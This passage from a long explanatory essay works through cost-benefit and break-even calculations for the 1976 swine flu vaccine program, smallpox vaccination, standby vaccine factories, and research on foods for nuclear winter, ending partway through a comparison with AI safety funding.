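Reuel Stallones, one of the CDC's advisers, later described the committee's reasoning as a grid with four boxes, one for each combination of program or no program and pandemic or no pandemic. In his view, public health suffered avoidable harm in only one box, a pandemic without a program. This view leaves out the people whom the vaccine injures when no pandemic comes.

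Let H be the harm that a project causes whether or not the disaster happens, in the same units as its cost. Then

net benefit = p × m × S − C − H

break-even probability = (C + H) / (m × S)

To apply this to 1976, suppose the pandemic would have been like the one in 1957, which killed more than 60,000 Americans, with deaths spread evenly over 213 million people. Experts thought flu vaccines were 60 to 80 percent effective, so take 70 percent. Assume also, for this example, that preventing a death is worth $1 million in 1976 money, which makes the $135 million budget equivalent to 135 deaths, and that a nonfatal case of Guillain-Barré is a tenth as bad as a death.

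| | 40 million vaccinated (what happened) | 200 million vaccinated (the plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths averted (m) | 13% | 66% |
| Deaths averted if the pandemic comes (m × S) | 7,900 | 39,400 |
| Cost in equivalent deaths (C) | 135 | 135 |
| Side effects in equivalent deaths (H) | 56 | 280 |
| Break-even probability without H | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Break-even probability with H | 2.4% | 1.1% |

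At the planned scale, the harm from side effects (H), valued in dollars, would have been about twice the program's budget. The budget was mostly fixed, but H grows with every injection. On these figures, the break-even probability stays above 0.7 percent however cheap the vaccine is.

If the pandemic would have been as bad as the one in 1957, most of the advisers' range of 2 to 20 percent is above both thresholds, so the program looks better than doing nothing. If it would have been a tenth as deadly, the thresholds rise to 24 and 11 percent. In his note, Mathews did not distinguish the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be severe.

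Sencer later defended the program in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, written with his colleague Donald Millar. They argue that if the virus had been spreading, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré. That is true, and flu itself may cause the syndrome. According to the review *Vaccine Hesitancy*, researchers have reported a risk several times as high after infection as after vaccination. But the argument assumes that p is 1, and the vaccine has only risks for someone who is never exposed to the virus.

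Officials could not have known H in March. A clinical trial of 3,000 people had about a 3 percent chance of including even one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 105,000. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance, did expect some neurological complications, though he didn't know how many. A reasonable estimate of H at the time would have been a wide range above zero.

By December most of the money had been spent, so stopping was right if the chance of a pandemic that winter had fallen below roughly 0.7 percent, the threshold based on side effects alone. In February 1977 the next health secretary released a combined vaccine for elderly and chronically ill people, which also protected against an ordinary strain called Victoria flu. Nobody had shown that this vaccine was safer, but Victoria flu had just broken out in a Miami nursing home.

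### Who should get the vaccine

Stephen Schoenbaum, Barbara McNeil and Joel Kavet did a formal calculation in 1976 and published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *The Swine-Influenza Decision*. Schoenbaum, a doctor who had worked at the CDC, had earlier compared ways of vaccinating against rubella. According to *From jurisdiction to veridiction*, a history of the economics of American vaccination policy, he and his coauthors on that study found a larger economic benefit from vaccinating 12-year-old girls than from vaccinating younger children of both sexes.

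For swine flu, the team used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Some of the scientists involved in the decision took part, and Neustadt and Fineberg report that they resented having to put numbers on their judgments. The team found that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it, including $3 billion among people at high risk. The main case assumed a 10 percent chance of an epidemic, 50 cents per person to buy the vaccine and another 50 cents to administer it. Even then, whether offering the vaccine to everyone was the best choice depended on the cost of giving the injections and on how many people would accept them.

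A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the high-risk group is the 40 million people whom federal advisers then counted. Vaccinating them costs $40 million, and their expected loss from the disease is $300 million. Vaccinating the other 173 million people costs another $173 million, and their expected loss is also $300 million. In an August poll, 53 percent of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated. At that rate, a vaccine that is 70 percent effective would protect about 37 percent of each group.

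| | Cost | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | $40 million | $111 million |
| Everyone else | $173 million | $111 million |
| Whole population | $213 million | $223 million |

The universal program's benefits barely exceed its costs overall, and only because the gain from vaccinating the high-risk group offsets the loss from vaccinating everyone else. The 22 extra blocking devices in New Zealand had the same problem. Counting side effects further weakens the case for vaccinating people outside the high-risk group.

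### Making the vaccine and waiting

Sencer's memo presented a single decision, "go or no go," to be made within two weeks. Manufacturers did need to order eggs for growing the virus by then, but the decision whether to vaccinate anyone had no such deadline.

At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had supported the program in March, also argued for waiting. He wanted trained local volunteers who could vaccinate everyone in an area within a day or two of an outbreak.

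CDC staff replied that a pandemic strain could spread across the country in less than two months, while a vaccination campaign would take two to three months and each person would need another two weeks to develop immunity. State officials who doubted the threat later claimed that they could have finished in six weeks to two months. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The World Health Organization recommended waiting, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, finds that it did so because its member states could produce so little vaccine. Its advice is therefore weak evidence that waiting was medically wiser.

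Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009), in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, describe the general problem as a choice between a small but nearly certain harm from acting early and an uncertain harm from the disease. Suppose the vaccine already exists, injecting it costs A, and waiting for the virus to reappear loses a fraction d of the benefit. The two options are worth

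vaccinate now: p × m × S − (A + H)

wait: p × [(1 − d) × m × S − (A + H)]

Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p) × (A + H) > p × d × m × S

The left side is what waiting saves if no pandemic comes, and the right side is the loss from delaying if one does. At the planned scale, H is 280 equivalent deaths. The budget included about $35 million for things other than vaccine, so A is 35.

| Chance of a pandemic | Waiting is better if delay loses less than |
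|---|---|
| 20% | 3% of the benefit |
| 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 0.5% | any amount |

If the chance of a pandemic is 10 percent, vaccinating immediately is better than waiting unless delay is almost harmless. This makes the case for Sencer's position stronger than the program's reputation suggests. But no vaccine was available in March, so officials could watch for outbreaks until October, including during the southern hemisphere's winter, without delaying any injections. Like further observations of an asteroid, this was worth doing because it could change what they did next.

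Suppose that if a pandemic was coming, there was a four-in-five chance that the virus would show itself somewhere by October. If it does not, a 10 percent estimate should fall to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2 percent

At that probability, waiting is better if delay would lose less than 36 percent of the benefit. Delay would have lost more than that on the CDC's timetable, but possibly less on the skeptical states' timetable. If a coming pandemic had a 19-in-20 chance of being detected, the estimate should fall to about 0.6 percent, and starting the injections would not be justified even if delay lost the whole benefit.

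The case for waiting in October depends on how quickly states could have vaccinated people and how informative the quiet months were. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have started manufacturing at once and named a trigger for the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Trained vaccinators, or vaccine factories kept ready, strengthen the case for waiting because they reduce d.

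### The smallpox threshold

The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, when the risk of serious side effects had become greater than the risk of catching the disease. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the government considered starting again in case someone used the virus as a weapon. *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (2003), by Samuel Bozzette and colleagues, calculates how likely an attack would have to be for vaccination to prevent more deaths than it caused, on average. It counts only deaths, so its threshold is the formula above with C set to zero: H / (m × S).

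"A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy" (2003) estimated that vaccinating health workers before any attack would kill 25 people nationwide. Vaccination would save more lives than it took if the chance of an attack on a building exceeded 22 percent, or if the chance of a large attack through airports exceeded 0.2 percent. Dividing 25 by each threshold gives the number of lives vaccination would save if the attack happened, about 110 for the building and 12,500 for the airports. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the type of attack, so a single figure for "the chance of a smallpox attack" would not have been enough to decide whether to vaccinate.

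Vaccinating the public as well would kill 482 people, and an attack would have to be much more likely to justify that. Waiting is also less dangerous with smallpox than with flu, because the vaccine can still protect people who receive it within a few days of exposure.

The government planned to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers and emergency responders. By late March 2003 about 26,000 civilians had received the vaccine, according to Contemporary Pediatrics. Many eligible people questioned whether they needed it before any attack, and asked who would compensate them if it made them ill. A nurse who accepts the vaccine bears all of its risk, while much of the benefit goes to patients and colleagues. A program can therefore have a positive expected value for the country and still not be worth the risk for the volunteers it needs.

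### Judging the decision by its outcome

The absence of a pandemic is weak evidence about whether the advisers' estimates were good, though many people called the swine flu program a fiasco because of it. A quiet winter had a 95 percent probability if the true chance of a pandemic was 5 percent, and an 80 percent probability if it was 20 percent, so the quiet winter favors the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2. It is stronger evidence against Kilbourne's view that a pandemic was "very likely." If he meant 80 percent, the quiet winter favors the 5 percent estimate over his by a factor of nearly five.

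A series of forecasts is much more informative than a single one. Suppose a committee assesses 20 separate alarms and none leads to a pandemic. The probability of that result is 36 percent if the chance of a pandemic was 5 percent each time, and 1.2 percent if the chance was 20 percent. This record favors the lower estimate by a factor of about 31.

The usual way to grade such a record is the Brier score, the average of

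(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 5 of 100 alarms turn out to be real, a forecaster who said 5 percent every time scores 0.0475, and one who said 20 percent scores 0.07. But one who always said zero scores 0.05, almost as good as the first, despite having called every real pandemic impossible. For rare disasters a logarithmic score is safer. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so the penalty for calling a real event impossible is infinite.

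Nobody could have graded the officials of 1976 this way, because they avoided giving numbers. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give the president a probability, although Cooper once offered "one to 99." Ford heard that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. As Neustadt and Fineberg point out, that statement was as true in July as in March, so it gave him no reason to reconsider after four months without an outbreak.

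They fault the officials for things that were visible beforehand, including tying the injections to the egg deadline and giving little thought to what would happen if no pandemic came, which nearly all the advisers thought more likely. Those criticisms would be just as valid if the virus had returned that winter and the vaccine had saved thousands of lives.

### The cost to public trust

The program may also have made people less willing to accept later vaccines. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on whether people sought vaccination. That harm belongs in H, and we can put it in the same units as the rest of H by estimating how many people will refuse a vaccine they would otherwise have taken.

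Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of a pandemic like that of 1957 in the following decade, and distrust lowers vaccination by 5 percentage points. With a vaccine that is 70 percent effective, the expected loss is

1/3 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 60,000 = 700 deaths

That is 35 times the roughly 20 deaths from Guillain-Barré among the 40 million people vaccinated. Adding it to H raises the program's break-even probability from 2.4 to about 11 percent, near the middle of the advisers' range. If distrust lowered vaccination by only half a percentage point, the break-even probability would be 3.3 percent.

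The 5 points are invented, and a real figure would be hard to get because researchers would need to know how many people would have accepted later vaccines without the 1976 program. The loss also depends on the outcome, since a program that stopped a real pandemic would probably have increased trust. A government that kept its vaccine in storage while people died would have lost trust too, as one of Sencer's colleagues warned him.

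Neustadt and Fineberg thought that the CDC had lost much of its standing with journalists and politicians, and that people could die as a result if the agency correctly predicted the next disaster. They were less sure that it had lost standing with the general public. Millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time because of the program, so it could even have increased later vaccination.

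## Spare vaccine capacity: the value of months saved

In 1976 the case for vaccinating at once rested on how much harm a delay would do. Factories that can quickly produce vaccine reduce that harm, and they injure nobody in years without a pandemic, but someone has to pay for them in all those years. During Covid, it took about two years from the detection of the virus to produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's people. Most of that time went into expanding production rather than inventing or approving vaccines.

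Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimate the value of building vaccine factories before a pandemic. Their program would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterward, and would let the world make enough vaccine for 70 percent of its population within six months. They estimate the net benefit at $504 billion for the world, or $61 billion for the United States if it ran a proportionate program alone. An earlier version, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), gave figures of over $400 billion and $47 billion.

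### From old epidemics to a yearly loss

The probabilities come from Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, who collected four centuries of epidemics. The frequency of epidemics has varied widely over that time, but the mix of mild and severe ones has been fairly stable. Glennerster and colleagues therefore take the mix from the whole record and the frequency from its latest 20 years. Seven of those years had an epidemic, and the model treats 38 percent of epidemics as large enough to count. Multiplying 7/20 by 0.38 gives 0.133, the first number in the formula:

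yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as i = 0.133 × (1 + 125 × (i − 0.001))^(−0.71)

Here i is the number of deaths per 1,000 people per year. The table applies the formula to today's population. Its last column shows how much of the expected death toll comes from pandemics at least that severe.

| Deaths per 1,000 a year | Deaths a year | Comes once in | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
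| 0.1 | 0.8 million | 47 years | 94% |
| 0.32 (Covid, in the model) | 2.5 million | 105 years | 87% |
| 1 | 8 million | 230 years | 77% |
| 5.7 (1918 flu, central estimate) | 45 million | 790 years | 55% |
| 17.8 (1918 flu, highest estimate) | 140 million | 1,800 years | 33% |

The exponent gives a tail index of 0.71, so the average depends heavily on the upper limit, as it does for the energy of asteroid impacts. Glennerster and colleagues set the limit at 17.8 and treat every worse pandemic as if it were that bad, so pandemics at the limit account for a third of the expected deaths. If they instead let severity rise as far as human extinction, the expected loss doubles.

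They value each death at $1.3 million, a world average. For lost output they fit a line to five outbreaks:

yearly output loss, as a percentage of world GDP = 2.09 × i^0.46

The line predicts economic damage of 1.2 percent for Covid, which actually cost 3.6 percent a year, and 4.7 percent for the 1918 flu, which cost about 2 percent. Deaths therefore don't predict economic damage well, but this matters less because deaths themselves make up 73 percent of the total loss. Lost schooling adds 72 cents for each dollar of lost output, the ratio seen during Covid.

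Together these figures imply about 240,000 expected deaths a year and a total expected loss of $427 billion at 2021 incomes. The paper's headline figure is $712 billion a year. It is higher because the losses grow with incomes, at 1.6 percent a year, and a constant sum with the same present value at a 4 percent discount rate has to be larger:

$427 billion × 0.04 / (0.04 − 0.016) = $712 billion

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues expect ten times as many deaths as the estimate above. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, they simulated the coming year 100,000 times and found an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, and a 2 to 3 percent yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid. These figures may be too low, because they leave out laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. Marani and colleagues estimate that environmental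 change could make extreme epidemics up to three times as likely in the coming decades.

### What seven months are worth

The program would add capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, three for every person alive. It needs that much because nobody knows beforehand which vaccine will work. In the model, 30 percent of the capacity makes a successful vaccine from the start, another 40 percent can switch to one after a delay, and the rest is useless during the pandemic.

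Without the program, governments would start expanding vaccine capacity only once a pandemic began. They would move fast, paying for factories before they knew which vaccines worked, and could reach about 4.5 billion courses a year. The program finishes vaccinating 70 percent of people about seven months sooner than that response would.

Shortening a vaccination campaign by seven months avoids less than seven months of unchecked harm, because the most vulnerable people get the first doses either way. The model assumes that vaccinating 13 percent of people removes 39.5 percent of the harm, vaccinating 50 percent removes 81.6 percent, and vaccinating 70 percent ends the pandemic. If doses arrive at a steady pace, harm over the whole campaign averages 38 percent of what it would be without a vaccine. Saving seven months therefore avoids 7 × 0.38, or about 2.7, months of unchecked harm.

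A pandemic that kills 2.5 million people a year would kill about 210,000 a month, or about 570,000 in 2.7 months. The model halves this, because treatments may already have removed some of the harm and some people will refuse the vaccine. It then multiplies by 0.8, the chance that any vaccine works. That leaves about 230,000 deaths averted, worth roughly $295 billion. The same steps give about $107 billion of output and $78 billion of schooling, so the seven months are worth about $480 billion in total.

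If such a pandemic comes once in 105 years, the expected benefit is $4.6 billion a year. The program costs about $7.4 billion a year, counting 4 percent interest on the initial $60 billion, so it would not pay for itself if no pandemic were worse than Covid and the factories stood idle between pandemics. The model understates the damage Covid did. The paper's table lists 21.3 million deaths over three years, nearly three times what an intensity of 0.32 implies. Using that toll and the actual loss of output raises the benefit in such a pandemic to about $1.4 trillion, but it also makes Covid a once-in-215-years event on the same curve. The expected benefit is then $6.3 billion a year, still less than the program's cost.

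The program passes because of pandemics worse than Covid. In the model, pandemics at least half as intense as Covid occur about once every 65 years and do, on average, four times as much harm as the one in the example. With those figures, the expected benefit is about $30 billion a year. In the full model, the harm from the next such pandemic is $8.4 trillion in present value, and the extra capacity averts $539 billion of it, or only about 6 percent.

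The world pays an extra $35 billion in present value for this, so the benefit-cost ratio is about 15. The cost is lower than the initial outlay because the model assumes that drug companies would rent the factories in normal years and cover 70 percent of their cost. If nobody rented them, the extra cost would be about $138 billion by the same formulas, and the ratio would be about 4.

A bigger program would still pay, though each further dollar achieves less:

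| Capacity (courses a year) | Initial cost | Net benefit | Net benefit per extra dollar of initial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | $30 billion | $303 billion | $10.10 |
| 24 billion | $60 billion | $504 billion | $6.70 |
| 45 billion | $113 billion | $705 billion | $3.80 |

An American program of proportionate size would initially cost about $2.5 billion. The estimate of its net benefit, $61 billion, is probably too low by American standards, because it applies the world's average mortality losses per person to every country. The US Department of Transportation values an averted death at about 11 times the world figure.

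A donor who could spend the money anywhere would judge the program differently. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues estimate that it costs $4,000 per year of life saved, counting only deaths. That is cheap for a government, at about a third of world GDP per person, but it is 80 to 160 times Coefficient Giving's bar of $25 to $50.

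### Where the chain could break

The first uncertainty is whether any vaccine will work. About 70 percent of vaccine programs in clinical trials over the past two decades failed. Backing several candidates helps, but less than it seems to, because similar vaccines tend to fail together. In August 2020, six Covid vaccines were in the last stage of trials, each with a 22 or 29 percent chance of success by one model's estimate. If their chances had been independent, the probability of at least one success would have been 85 percent, but Glennerster, Che and colleagues put it at 73 percent.

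The standing program therefore divides its capacity between factories for mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, and factories for vaccines grown in cells or eggs. In the model, there is a 50 percent chance that both kinds work, a 15 percent chance that only mRNA vaccines do, and a 15 percent chance that only the others do.

Reserve factories may also fail when governments need them. Emergent BioSolutions, an American company with reserve contracts, could not supply Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine as agreed because of contamination in its plant. Using reserve factories for routine vaccines would keep the equipment working and the staff in practice. But a factory that makes childhood vaccines may be too important to interrupt, and very few such factories switched to Covid vaccines. It is best to use reserve factories for products that the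 world could do without for a year. In 2022 Germany contracted with five manufacturers to keep production lines that they could activate quickly.

People also have to accept the vaccine. During Covid, supply was the bigger obstacle in poor countries. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, fewer than 8 percent of people in Africa had received one. People there would probably have taken extra doses. Refusal was more common in rich countries, so more of the extra capacity might go unused there. Even a well-accepted vaccine might not end a pandemic once 70 percent of people are vaccinated, which the model assumes it would. The Covid vaccines did not, but they prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year.

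Some of the factories might exist without the program. At their peak, manufacturers made 580 million doses of mRNA Covid vaccine a month, enough to cover 70 percent of the world in a little over a year and a half. Glennerster and colleagues reported that owners were closing or converting some of this capacity as demand fell, so the program would add more than if all of it had survived. They also assume that a quarter of the new capacity would replace factories that governments would otherwise build during the pandemic.

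They tested each input by changing it alone until the program was no longer worth its cost. Pandemics would have to be 20 times as rare, so that one at least half as intense as Covid came once in 1,300 years. At least two have come since 1918, so the conclusion hardly depends on the probability. The share of harm left for vaccines to prevent would have to fall from 50 percent to 3 percent. Even if the lives saved were given no value, the savings in output and schooling would justify the cost.

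These tests make the result look safer than it is, because several inputs could be wrong together. If pandemics are half as frequent, a vaccine is half as likely to work, half as many people accept it and the factories save half as much time, the benefit falls to a sixteenth and the program roughly breaks even. If the factories earn no rent, the program roughly breaks even after only two of these halvings. The share averted deserves more scrutiny than the frequency of pandemics because it is a product of most of these uncertain inputs.

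### Why companies build too little

In early 2021, the capacity to make one more course of Covid vaccine a year was worth about $5,800 to the world, but vaccines sold for $6 to $40. This is partly because a vaccinated person protects others and helps the economy reopen, but will pay only for their own protection. Governments could pay more on everyone's behalf, but voters dislike companies that profit from a pandemic.

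A higher price would not solve the problem by itself, because a company gets the same price whether it delivers early or late. Suppose it sells a vaccine course for $40 and could deliver seven months sooner. At 4 percent interest, being paid earlier is worth 93 cents per course. The extra capacity costs about $2.50 per course to build, plus upkeep, and the next big pandemic may be 65 years away. The company should not build the extra capacity unless it expects to take sales from rivals.

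Penalties for late delivery don't work well either, because a penalty close to the social cost of delay would bankrupt most companies. Glennerster and colleagues recommend that governments pay for production capacity instead of ordering doses. An order may only move one country ahead of another in the queue, while a new production line shortens the wait for everyone. Because other countries benefit too, each country has an incentive to let its neighbors pay, although the American figures suggest that a rich country would gain by acting alone.

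### Why governments cut the budget

Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect," in which spending rises during an emergency and falls soon after. If a significant pandemic occurs once in 65 years on average, a government that serves for four years has only a 6 percent chance of facing one. A government that pays for spare vaccine factories will therefore probably leave office before voters see them used.

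Voters may make this worse. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, even though $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters want prevention, contrary to the usual conclusion. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent the reverse. The preference held when respondents were given opposing arguments, and it held among Republicans and people who distrust the government. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

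These findings can both be right. Survey respondents learn about prevention before giving their opinion, whereas few voters hear about a dike that held or a factory on standby. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators underestimate their constituents' interest in prevention, so they have little reason to publicize it. However, the survey respondents were not a random sample, and they could say they favored prevention without giving anything up. The ballot measures are better evidence because they were real votes, but campaigners may put a measure on the ballot only when they expect to win. If lack of information is the main problem, governments could gain support by publicizing their preparations.

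### Research and the American cancellations of 2025

Factories shorten only the time after a vaccine is ready. The 100 Days Mission, a 2021 G7 plan, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a threat, and also calls for more factories kept "warm." In the worked example, finishing the campaign a month sooner through faster production saves 0.38 months of unchecked harm, while having the vaccine a month sooner saves a full month because the whole campaign moves forward. Research can also produce vaccines that work against future strains. *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine* (Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a vaccine effective against all Covid variants would be worth $1.5 trillion to $2.6 trillion more to Americans than boosters for each variant. That estimate assumes the vaccine exists, so a funder has to multiply it by the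 chance that the research succeeds.

The United States has since cut this kind of research. In May 2025 the government revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5, HHS, the US health department, announced it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for emergency medical research. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists 22 affected projects, including another vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reported that the department would start no new mRNA projects but would let some final-stage contracts finish.

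HHS argued that mRNA vaccines are ineffective against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu. The Covid vaccines did eventually protect poorly against infection, but a vaccine that mainly prevents deaths still prevents most of the loss in the model.

The cancellations lower the chance that a vaccine works and may lengthen the wait for it, but they don't change how often pandemics occur. If the whole world gave up mRNA, the chance of a successful vaccine in the model would fall from 80 to 65 percent. The remaining factories would also be slower to adapt, since the model assumes that switching a production line to a successful vaccine takes two months for mRNA and six months for other types. One country's cuts have a much smaller effect, because other governments and companies can continue working on mRNA.

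Even a small increase in the chance of a working vaccine could outweigh the savings from canceling the work. In the model, vaccination in the next significant pandemic is worth $246 billion without any new factories, assuming an 80 percent chance of success, so each percentage point of that chance is worth about $3 billion. The total cost of the canceled work was about $1.1 billion, so stopping it was a loss for the world if it would have raised the chance of success by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The United States receives only part of the benefit, so its own threshold is higher, between 5 and 6 points at the world's average value of life. Both thresholds are lower if the government had already spent some of the money, or if the research would also have made a vaccine available sooner.

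## Foods that grow without sunlight: many estimates of one project

Economists can use data from four centuries of epidemics to value spare vaccine factories. There has never been a large nuclear war, so researchers who want to prepare for the famine after one have to guess how likely the war is, how much it would darken the sky and how much a food plan would help. Several people have multiplied such guesses together. By one estimate, research on foods that grow without sunlight is hundreds of times as cost-effective as research on AI safety. By another, a similar project is slightly more likely than not to do less good per dollar than a typical GiveWell charity.

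### How much smoke would rise

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If the fires are intense enough, they push soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and it can stay there for years. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the ground cools and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. The severe form of this cooling is called nuclear winter.

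Climate models start from an assumed amount of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, uses simulations with 5 million tonnes for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million tonnes for one between the United States and Russia. Scientists largely agree that this much soot would cool the planet if it reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether it would.

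At Congress's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modeling of its own, but found that researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, how much black carbon the fires would emit and how high the smoke would rise. It also warned that uncertainty builds up along the chain from explosions to famine.

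In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests influence their scientists' judgment. Critics of the university scientists suspect them of exaggerating to promote disarmament. Neither suspicion helps to establish how high soot rises. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the subject in 2027.

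How much a nuclear war would cool the climate matters a great deal for any food project. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) looks for neglected causes that donors could fund. In the model behind its *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, a war with at least 100 detonations has a one-in-four chance of causing more than 0.66°C of cooling. That figure rises only to 1.24°C for wars with over 1,000 detonations, but it rises to 3°C if each explosion produces at least a tenth of the soot that leading university scientists predict.

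### Two versions of one multiplication

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, factories can turn plant fiber into sugar, and some bacteria make protein from natural gas. Seaweed and crops in simple tropical greenhouses can grow with much less light than usual. The world stores roughly half a year of food. By one estimate, if a war led to five years of blocked sunlight and nobody gave aid or migrated, about 90 percent of the war's survivors would starve. Storing enough food for five years would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would raise prices for people who are already hungry.

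Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, estimated the value of spending up to about $100 million on planning and research, such as working out how to convert a factory that makes fish feed from bacteria into one that makes human food. David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which does this kind of research.

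The paper measures severity as the share of humanity's long-term potential that a disaster would destroy. Extinction would destroy all of it. A war could destroy part of it if civilization never fully recovered, or if the survivors ended up under a lasting tyranny. There are two versions of the model. One relies partly on a survey of researchers, and the other on the judgment of Anders Sandberg, a coauthor. These are their average inputs for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia:

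| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of long-term potential lost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the research would avert | 30% | 20% |
| Years before the research goes out of date | 20 | 75 |
| Long-term potential saved (product) | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

The products differ only threefold, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because differences between the two versions happen to offset each other. The versions differ sixfold on how much of the future a war would destroy, and nearly fourfold in the opposite direction on how long the research would stay useful.

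They don't offset each other for smaller disasters. The paper also considers a sudden 10 percent drop in world food production, which could follow a regional nuclear war, a big volcanic eruption or bad weather on several continents at once. The survey version gives

3% a year × 13% lost × 30% averted × 20 years = 2.3%

and Sandberg's gives

0.9% × 0.03% × 30% × 75 years = 0.006%

In the survey version, most of the benefit comes from disasters that would cut the world's food supply by 10 percent. Respondents thought, on average, that such a disaster would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13 percent. One example in the survey question was the eruption that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, which did no obvious damage to that potential.

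The probability of war has a somewhat firmer basis. The survey version starts from a 2013 analysis by Anthony Barrett and colleagues of how a false alarm could set off a war. Denkenberger and colleagues represent its result as a beta distribution, a curve for unknown probabilities with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a / (a + b). Each year without a war adds 1 to b. The starting values are 0.61 and 30.19, which give an average of 2 percent a year. After 47 quiet years, the average falls to

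0.61 / (0.61 + 30.19 + 47) = 0.8 percent

Allowing for further quiet years then lowers the estimate to about 0.6 percent. This estimate covers only wars between the United States and Russia that start by mistake, so the full probability of a large nuclear war should be higher.

### A simulation of opinions

Both versions are Monte Carlo models, with up to 32,000 random draws from the range of each input. Dutch engineers used the same method for dikes, but they could check many of their inputs against measurements. Here most of the important inputs are opinions. A simulation shows what follows from those opinions and how far they differ, but not whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

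ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight were authors of the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED, according to the paper. Each run of the model uses one of the eight answers, chosen at random. Estimates of the potential lost in a full-scale nuclear war ranged from 1 to 90 percent, so the 42 percent average depends heavily on who replied. If one more person had answered 1 percent, the average would have fallen to about 37 percent.

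The wording may also have pushed answers upward. One question asked for the "percent mitigation" that $100 million of research would achieve, which assumes that it would achieve some. The paper acknowledges these biases and says they probably favor resilient foods.

### The comparison with AI safety

To show that the research deserved funding, the paper compares it with work on AI safety, which many people concerned about existential risk already considered their top priority. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. The AI half of the model is also a chain of multiplications:

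1. The total existential risk over the next 100 years is 16 percent, and 26 percent of it comes from AI, which makes 4.2 percent. A direct estimate of the AI risk gives 8 percent. Weighting the first result by two-thirds and the second by one-third gives about 5.4 percent.
2. By the time dangerous AI arrives, 500 people will be working on safety. Doubling their total work would avert another 3 percent of the risk, or 0.006 percent per added researcher.
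3. The first added researcher is worth 1.4 times the average, because returns diminish. Hiring one person now eventually brings 2.3 people into the field. One hire therefore averts about 0.019 percent of the AI risk.
4. Multiplied by 5.4 percent, this saves about 0.001 percent of humanity's long-term potential. The researcher costs $6 million over a career.

On these averages, $1 million of AI safety work saves about 0.00017 percent of the long-term future. The same sum spent on food research saves 0.019 percent in the survey version and 0.013 percent in Sandberg's version, counting only nuclear war. Food research therefore looks roughly 75 to 110 times as cost-effective.

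The published ratios for the average dollar are much lower:

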